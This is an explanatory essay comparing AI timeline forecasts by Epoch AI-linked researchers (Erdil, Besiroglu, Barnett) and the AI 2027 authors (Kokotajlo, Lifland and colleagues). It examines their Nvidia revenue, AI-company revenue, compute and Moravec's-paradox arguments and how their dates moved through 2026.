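# The case for longer AI timelines made by Epoch AI researchers, and their debate with the AI 2027 authors

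## Who forecasts what, and how have their dates moved?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, such as being able to do any job that people now do from a computer. People who follow the field closely disagree by decades. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of the research institute Epoch AI, have long disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to take over all remote work in roughly two decades. *AI 2027*, published that same month by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, by the end of 2027.

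Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later by a couple of years and then earlier again, while Erdil has only moved his earlier. The long forecasts have always been the views of individual researchers, not of Epoch as a whole. Erdil wrote in 2025 that many of his colleagues there expected much faster progress than he did.

### What the dates refer to

Part of the apparent gap arises because the two sides forecast different events. Erdil's main milestone is full automation of remote work, when AI can do every task that people now do remotely on a computer. The AI Futures Project focuses mostly on narrower milestones that it expects to come earlier. Its Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher, a stronger system, would rather rely on it alone than on a team of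 the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is stronger still, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the closest match to Erdil's milestone.

So a person could expect an Automated Coder in 2027 and full automation of remote work in 2040 without contradiction. Much of the debate is about how much time will pass between those two events.

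Forecasters can also talk past one another by dating different events. In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes three dates: when a system with given abilities exists, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Economists' milestones, such as a jump in GDP growth, track effects on the world and can trail the technology by years.

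### Erdil's dates and the split inside Epoch

*AI Timelines* is a three-hour written dialogue held in November 2023 between Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Erdil. Each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians, the dates by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened, were roughly 2027 for Kokotajlo (4 years away), 2036 for Cotra (13 years) and 2063 for Erdil (40 years).

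Erdil's median of 40 years combined two possibilities. Cotra and Kokotajlo both estimated how much computing power a transformative AI would need and then asked when developers would have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model of this kind, built by the researcher Tom Davidson, captured most of what matters. He said that if he accepted the model outright, he would end up agreeing with Cotra. If the model was badly wrong, he saw no other clear path to transformative AI and fell back on much longer timescales. Growing confidence in the computing-power approach should therefore shorten his median a good deal, even if his other views stay the same.

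By early 2025 Erdil had come down to about 30 years, a figure he gave on an Epoch podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett. The episode is the best record of the range of opinion at the institute. Their test was when GDP growth, in the United States or perhaps the world, would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett described the two of them as the extremes of opinion at Epoch and said two other colleagues, Pablo and Anson, were close to his own view. He also pointed out that his view was not especially bold by outside standards. They reckoned that Barnett's timeline was around a third as long as Erdil's, and that the timeline of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was around a third as long as Barnett's.

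Barnett's forecast depended heavily on the milestone. His median for economic growth of 30% a year was 20 years away or slightly more, but he expected the technology itself sooner. Even given an AI that was as good as people at everything and cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would reach that rate.

Erdil had shortened his forecast mainly because of AI companies' revenue. In 2023 he had guessed that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within a decade. By the time of the podcast, OpenAI was forecasting $100 billion for 2029, and he no longer found that implausible. He had also underrated AI's progress in mathematics, but he thought this was weak evidence about the economy. Barnett asked why, if every revision went in the same direction, he didn't revise all the way at once. Erdil replied that he had not updated often enough to suspect a bias.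 He has shortened his forecast at least twice since then, which strengthens Barnett's objection.

On 26 April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it arriving within 10. Erdil based the estimate on trends in chip revenue and computing power. The estimate had dropped from 30 years to 20 in a few months at most, which is more than new evidence could easily justify, so it is safer to treat both figures as rough.

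That month he and Besiroglu also appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Erdil gave 2045 as his date for AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker can. Besiroglu told listeners to move that date earlier by five years or 20%, which gives about 2040 or 2041. The transcript's first chapter is headed "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). The heading has probably made Erdil sound more sceptical than he was, since 2045 was only two decades away.

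### Mechanize

By then Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is to automate all work. Patel disclosed that he was an investor. Long timelines don't necessarily conflict with starting such a firm. Erdil called his own 20 years "quite aggressive" by the standards of most people in the world, and he and Besiroglu both expected explosive economic growth once automation became broad. The company gave its founders a financial stake in the subject of their forecasts, though it is hard to say whether that would push their dates earlier or later.

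Mechanize builds simulated software workplaces for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. In these workplaces, an agent adds features, deploys applications or debugs code it has never seen. The system grades the result automatically, and AI developers use the grades to train and test their models. One test gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. Investors valued the company at $500 million in April 2026.

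Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, reported talks in August over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for Google to hire Mechanize's staff. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from August. Erdil now works there too, so the best-known advocates of long timelines are employed by one of the companies whose progress they were forecasting.

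### Kokotajlo, Lifland and the AI 2027 team

By the time it was published, *AI 2027* described a faster timeline than its authors' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in the summer of 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028. His co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone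 slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028.

Over the rest of 2025, the team's forecast dates moved even later. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

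Two changes explain much of the shift to earlier dates. The first was in how fast they thought AI models' time horizon was growing. The evaluator METR measures this as the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland settled on 4.5. The second was in what Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need to do. He had believed it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced that to one-year tasks after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The faster doubling rests on measurements, while the lower requirement is a judgement about how much skill the job demands, and other people could reasonably set it elsewhere.

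The *AI 2027* team disagreed among themselves in August, as Epoch's researchers had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three dates for the Automated Coder: November 2027 from Kokotajlo, January 2029 from Brendan Halstead and January 2030 from Lifland. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a co-author of *AI 2027* saw a one-in-ten chance that even this early milestone would arrive more than a quarter of a century after the date Erdil had given for the automation of all remote work.

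In the same post, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. If a deliberate slowdown is at all likely, these dates are earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen would be.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They computed a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means that progress is matching the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

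In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence spans 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. At 0.65 times that pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51 months, in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached the same result, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates back somewhat.

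As more data arrived, the grade rose to about 75% in July and to a range of 70 to 90% in August. The AI Futures Project thought the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security described in the story. The largest numerical miss was on public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds, though the project now doubts that it chose a good survey to measure this.

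The authors graded their own predictions, which invites suspicion, but they published their misses as well as their hits, and the February score was low enough to be mildly embarrassing. A more serious problem is that the overall score depends on which predictions one counts and how one averages them. In February, the authors chose to average over categories, which gave 65%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% by the median.

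### The revisions of November 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier after a report from METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo's previous forecast gave even odds of one arriving before 2029. The group puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65%.

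On this measure, actual progress has overtaken the scenario, and the August grade is out of date. But the measure covers only one company, and the speed-up would be much smaller near the bottom of METR's range. Mowshowitz thinks the revision is in the right direction but puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, has grown less comfortable with his own earlier explainer, which largely confirmed METR's findings. He now considers computing power for experiments a likely driver of the acceleration. He also objects to the leap from faster research to superintelligence, which people with long timelines have usually doubted. He argues that evidence that AI speeds up AI research doesn't show whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else.

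Erdil still expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does, but less firmly than before. The two met again on 27 November, and Patel, who had expected a debate, found the discussion surprisingly amicable (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040. He sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, unless companies slow down.

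Erdil's probability of a software-only singularity has arguably changed more than his median. Such a singularity is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster while the stock of chips barely grows. In April 2025 he gave it about a 10% chance of happening over the following decade, and in November 2026 he gave it a 10 to 20% chance within three years. He defined the event slightly differently each time, but he clearly came to think it more likely to happen soon.

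In 2023 the two men's median forecasts were about 36 years apart. They are now perhaps 12 or 13 years apart, and nearly all of the change is due to Erdil revising his forecast. This comparison is rough because "full automation" may include physical work as well as remote work. If it does, Erdil's date for remote work alone would be earlier than 2040, and the gap would be smaller.

| Person | Date of statement | Milestone | Median |
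|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years (about 2063) |
| Cotra | November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 13 years (about 2036) |
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years (about 2027) |
| Erdil | Early 2025 | Any job that could be done remotely | 30 years (about 2055) |
| Barnett | Early 2025 | GDP growth above 5% a year | 10 to 15 years (2035 to 2040) |
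| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
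| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

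## What do revenue and computing power imply about the date?

Erdil's estimate of 20 years came from two rough calculations, one about money and one about computing power. He chose to extend the trend in revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, which publishes accounts every quarter and sells to large technology firms as well as AI companies. He chose this trend because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and labour's share of the American economy has changed so slowly that extending it would give an estimate of a century or more.

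### The $20 trillion threshold

To turn a revenue trend into a date, Erdil needed a revenue level that would correspond to full automation of remote work, and he used the wages that AI would replace. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because such jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

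His starting point matches the company's accounts. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to 26 January 2025, or about $157 billion a year. To reach $20 trillion, annual revenue would have to grow 127-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings.

Erdil drew three curves. With steady exponential growth, Nvidia gets there in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace it would need about 250 years, which Erdil thought clearly too pessimistic. He preferred a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. (On a straight line it falls by half.)

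### Does any slowdown give decades?

Erdil wrote that the figure of 30% mattered for the exact date but not for his conclusion, since any slowdown at all would yield multi-decade timelines. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Seven doublings in 7.5 years means one every 1.07 years. If the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling, every doubling takes *q* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before it, and the total is

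1.07 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁶) years.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $20 trillion | Implied revenue, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 7.5 | $122 billion |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10.5 | $117 billion |
| 20% | 12 | 16 | $112 billion |
| 30% | 19 | 28 | $107 billion |
| Straight line | 123 | 248 | $74 billion |

A mild slowdown in growth adds only three years to the estimate. Growth has to slow by about 24% per doubling before the estimate reaches 20 years, so the case for multiple decades depends on a steep slowdown. Erdil gave little reason for choosing a slowdown of 30% per doubling over 15%.

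A steep slowdown also makes the choice of threshold matter far more. On the 30% curve, the seventh doubling takes nine years, so lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would shorten the wait from 28 years to 19. Keeping the original $30 trillion would lengthen it to about 35. On the exponential curve, the same changes move the date by about a year or less. Erdil chose $20 trillion by judgement, and on his preferred curve a higher or lower threshold would move the date by several years.

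### The dotcom comparison

Erdil's main evidence for a slowdown was the history of the internet. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, and is still below $10 trillion. He counted ten doublings in the 1990s and at most two since, after inflation.

The second count is probably a little low. Going from $800 billion to $10 trillion would be 3.6 doublings. American consumer prices have about doubled since 2000, which leaves up to 2.7 doublings after inflation. Two real doublings would imply revenue of about $6 trillion. Even so, growth clearly collapsed when the industry was already large.

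The implications for AI are less clear, because the internet is a single example and Erdil himself expected AI to escape the limits that stopped the internet. He thought AI could eventually automate most of the economy and pay for its own expansion, but he didn't expect that to begin until AI had already automated a great deal. Kokotajlo's side thinks it could begin much earlier, with AI research. A later section covers that feedback loop.

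### Nvidia's revenue since the essay

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, an annual rate of $463 billion. That is close to what a 10% slowdown per doubling would have produced. It is slightly below the exponential curve, somewhat above Erdil's preferred curve and far above the straight line. The table favors Erdil's curve because it assumes the first doubling runs at full speed. If growth had begun to slow immediately, his 30% curve would have reached only about $96 billion.

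Nvidia's revenue is not following the straight line that Erdil described. Its annualised revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter, almost four times the pace he described. He had also pointed to the falling growth rates in Nvidia's quarterly reports. Year-on-year growth did keep falling for a while, from 78% when he wrote to 62% in the quarter to October 2025, but then climbed back above 100%.

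Two of Nvidia's forecasts suggest slower growth. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, which includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Over a normal 13 weeks that would be about $121 billion, almost exactly on Erdil's 30% curve. But Nvidia tends to beat its forecasts. It had forecast $108 billion for the previous quarter, when revenue was $115.8 billion. For the following fiscal year, it expects growth of about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Revenue would then double every 1.24 years, slightly slower than Erdil's exponential.

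Less than two years of data is too little to show which curve Nvidia is following. It has completed about 1.6 of the seven doublings, and so far the exponential and 30% curves differ by only $15 billion a quarter. They will be much easier to tell apart by January 2029, when the exponential curve reaches about $525 billion a quarter and the 30% curve about $245 billion.

The data do change the date that a slowdown starting now would imply. Nvidia needs another 5.4 doublings, which it would complete in early 2032 at its present pace. If growth fell by 30% per doubling from now on, it would complete them around 2040. The same assumption gave about 2053 when applied from the start of 2025. Erdil's current median for full automation is also 2040, though that may be a coincidence.

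A more basic problem, raised by a commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not what AI produces. Nvidia's annualised revenue is more than twice that of the whole generative AI industry, so the curve partly reflects what investors hope AI will earn. If investors lose confidence, Nvidia's revenue could fall while AI keeps improving.

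### What AI companies earn

Revenue from selling AI itself is closer to what Erdil wanted to measure, and he and Besiroglu both made testable predictions about it. The low end of Erdil's 2023 guess was that a leading AI company would have revenue of $30 billion a year within a decade. Even then, he wrote in the dialogue with Cotra and colleagues, the industry would resemble today's technology sector, "valuable but not economically transformative".

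OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $1 billion in August 2023, according to Epoch AI, so Erdil's figure implied growth of about 40% a year. Three years later, OpenAI's revenue was over $40 billion. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms while OpenAI books only its own share. But Erdil's 2023 revenue forecast was far too low, since both companies passed his ten-year figure in under three years.

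In April 2025, Patel asked Besiroglu what would change his mind. Besiroglu gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue and said that reaching it would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Erdil added that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the world economy.

The August figures meet neither threshold. OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year, and at that rate it would pass $100 billion in mid-2027 and $500 billion in late 2028. Besiroglu named no deadline, so the 40% forecast can't be scored yet, but it looks low. His higher threshold is more useful because he said in advance that reaching it would change his mind. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company earns about $140 billion a year in 2027. Anthropic would reach that level by spring 2027 if its revenue tripled annually.

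You and Bye are unsure how long such growth can last. The two companies' combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. This could be a one-off jump, like the one that followed ChatGPT, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to pay for. Growth showed faint signs of slowing within the year. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though You and Bye call this calculation very naive.

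### How the AI Futures Project gets an earlier date from revenue

Kokotajlo's group also extrapolates revenue but gets very different results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) started with the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, revenue reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this result some weight but acknowledged that growth had levelled off in every earlier fast-growing technology sector, and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

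The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues uses revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder, a narrower milestone than Erdil's, will arrive. It relates the leading AI developer's revenue to a combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best models gain about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess what the leading company's revenue will be when an Automated Coder arrives. They expect growth to slow soon, so they assume a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

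Their two other methods extrapolate time horizons and coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, and his overall forecast of November 2027 is only a month earlier than the model's, so the revenue method must point to around the end of 2027. He took the agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. The revenue method also ignores changes in profit margins and in how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

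This date differs from Erdil's mostly because the two extrapolate different trends. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing sixfold a year, it would reach Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion before the end of 2029. Nvidia's revenue, which doubles about once a year, would not reach it until 2032, even if growth didn't slow.

Kokotajlo's older objection is that revenue lags behind what AI can do. In 2023 he argued that if AI progress stopped, companies would keep building products from existing models for years and earn far more from them by 2030. AI companies could also use a new ability internally long before the rest of the economy did. You and Bye agree that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving. This lag is a serious problem for Erdil's threshold, because full automation of remote work is defined by what AI *can* do, and $20 trillion in sales would come only after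 customers had adopted it. The lag also weakens the AI Futures Project's method, since some of the recent revenue growth must come from more people using abilities that AI already had.

### Matching the world's brains

In his other calculation, Erdil set revenue aside and estimated when the world's AI chips would match the total computing power of human brains. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, because the last tasks to be automated would be ones that evolution has made people very good at (Moravec's paradox, discussed in the next section).

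Erdil estimated that if computing prices keep falling on trend, a dollar spent on chips 20 years from now will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) over the chips' working life. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP annually, or roughly 10²⁶ per second. He put one human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which makes about 10²⁵ for eight billion people. By around 2045, AI would therefore have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

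That tenfold margin matters because Erdil's own argument requires only parity with all human brains. He estimated that Nvidia's data-centre chips totalled about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024. If that total grows steadily to 10²⁶ in 2045, it rises by 66% a year and takes about four and a half years to grow tenfold. It would therefore reach parity around 2040.

Counting everyone is also odd when the question is about remote work. If a tenth of the world's people did such work, chips would match their brains around 2036. Those people work only about a quarter of the hours in a week, while chips can run all the time, which moves the date to about 2033. The estimate for a single brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, and each factor of ten moves every date by four and a half years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that Hans Moravec,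 who pioneered this kind of forecast, predicted human-level AI by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. The calculation is compatible with almost any date from the late 2020s to the 2050s, so it lends little support to 2045 in particular.

Spending is also ahead of Erdil's schedule. He called $10 trillion a year "an enormous amount of investment", a hundred times what buyers spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre sales are now running at $430 billion a year, which is nearly a third of the doublings needed to reach $10 trillion, in about two years. The rest of the increase in computing power has to come from cheaper chips, and more money can't speed up that progress as easily.

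### Revenue per chip

An AI worker might need less computing power than a brain to earn the same money. Developers can train a model once and run many copies, and they could use scarce chips to replace only the most productive people. Erdil accepted that this would matter eventually but saw no sign of it in 2025. The world had computing power equal to a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and annual AI revenue was in the low tens of billions of dollars, or about $10,000 per chip, close to world output per person. He said that revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT, although models had improved enormously, and that it might even fall by 2030.

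Industry revenue has since grown to between $175 billion and $200 billion a year, so the ratio would still be $10,000 if the world now had about 20 million H100 equivalents. A crude estimate is 18 million. Erdil's figures imply that there were about 4 million at the end of 2024 and that each cost at least $25,000. Nvidia sold roughly $355 billion of data-centre equipment between then and July 2026, which would add 14 million at $25,000 each. Better value from newer chips and sales by other makers would raise the total, while a higher starting price or delays in installation would lower it. Revenue per H100 equivalent has therefore probably stayed within a factor of two of $10,000, and Erdil's claim has held up much better than his revenue forecasts.

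However, most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has also grown much faster than the supply of chips, so they must have been using a larger share of the total, earning more from each chip, or both. Their share can't keep rising forever. Epoch AI expects that, within a few years, the top companies' growth could depend more on total chip production, which would be hard to speed up because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. From then on, their revenue could keep tripling only if each chip earned far more than it does now, and Erdil expected no such rise until AI had automated much of the economy.

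## Which human skills does AI still lack, and how fast is it gaining them?

When Erdil compared the world's chips with the world's brains, he assumed that the last parts of remote work would be hard for AI, however good it became at mathematics or coding. He and Besiroglu base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's 1988 claim that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

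### Why old skills should be harder

Besiroglu gave Patel an evolutionary explanation for the paradox. People have used advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years and have played chess for far less. Natural selection has had little time to improve these skills, and being good at them did little for survival, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat us. Seeing and moving are far older, and evolution has refined them heavily.

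Erdil (2024) gave a fuller version of this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, so genes can't contain what a person knows, and evolution could only improve how the brain learns. He estimated that a brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP by age 30. Leading AI models had already used at least as much computing power and far more data. He concluded that where people still do better, their brains must have better algorithms, which he expected to find in skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival.

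Such skills look easy because nearly everyone has them to about the same degree. Erdil therefore suggested, as a rough guide, that the wider the gap between a typical person and the best people at a task, the sooner AI should take it over. He expected early automation of the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels and digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected AI to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

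This ranking fits poorly with a forecast that remote work will take a long time to automate, since the jobs automated last are physical and most of those automated first are remote. The forecast also depends on the claim that the skill of acting sensibly over long periods evolved long ago. Patel thought it was recent, because other animals can't plan for surroundings they didn't evolve in, and concluded that AI should acquire it quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them better material to learn from.

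*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or far too hard for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they would seem to support the paradox even if no general rule existed.

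Besiroglu's practical point holds despite this objection. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but the link is weaker in AI. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini was perhaps the best model at contest problems, but it was not the most helpful to working programmers. Erdil gave the example of Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. It got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have told a player how to leave.

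Some of this unevenness remains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models usually take roughly five months to gain six points. But the paradox predicts early success in both fields, and the gap between either field and messier work could be much wider.

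Erdil also inferred that AI would be slow and costly at the last tasks it learned. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but were less than ten times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. Later models have become faster at the same kind of task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, while its predecessor needed 75 and scored lower. The slow and costly phase may therefore be short, though this doesn't refute Erdil's claim, which concerns tasks that AI has only just learned.

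### Mathematics

In the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and colleagues, Erdil guessed that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in five years. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores 20 months later, in July 2025. A year after that, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

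In April 2025, Erdil asked whether a reasoning model had ever produced a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, including one minor enough for a Sunday magazine. He said he had never seen one, which he found remarkable given how much knowledge the models contained.

AI passed that bar within about a year. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then helped prove that infinitely many pairs of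 primes lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Besiroglu made a stricter version of the complaint. He said that models were poor at inventing conceptual schemes that make later work possible, and that a proof or counterexample doesn't necessarily provide such a scheme.

Erdil could fairly reply that he listed mathematics among the skills to be automated early in December 2024, so the paradox predicts success there. The results therefore don't count heavily against his view of other skills. But progress on the Olympiad was three times as fast as he had guessed. His list also included the reasoning parts of AI research, which Kokotajlo expects AI to automate first.

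### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu estimated how far AI still had to go by counting major abilities. Over about ten years, developers had increased the computing power used to train the largest models by a factor of one billion to ten billion. He saw about three big gains in that time, in complex games, language, and abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. That is roughly one gain every three years, or one for each thousandfold increase in training compute.

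AI might still need to learn to stay coherent over very long tasks, act autonomously, and understand images and sound as fully as people do. If each ability takes three years, AI would have all three by 2034. If each instead requires a thousandfold increase in computing power, the three together would require nine more tenfold increases. Besiroglu thought only three or four were possible before computing took up a sizeable share of world output. His own date of about 2040 would fit five missing abilities at three years each.

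How fast AI seems to be gaining abilities depends on what counts as one ability. Besiroglu grouped reasoning, coding and mathematics together but listed long tasks and autonomy separately, although an agent that loses track of a long task can hardly work alone. If AI gained six abilities in the past decade instead of three, each took half as long on average.

| Abilities gained in the past decade | Abilities still missing | Date at the past rate | Tenfold rises in compute needed |
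|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2028 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2034 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 2043 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 | Late 2026 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | Late 2029 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2034 | 9 |

The method also assumes that abilities arrive one at a time, but a single larger model could bring several. Erdil himself has warned against forecasting from AI's current limits. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he gave the example of Frey and Osborne, who wrongly predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency.

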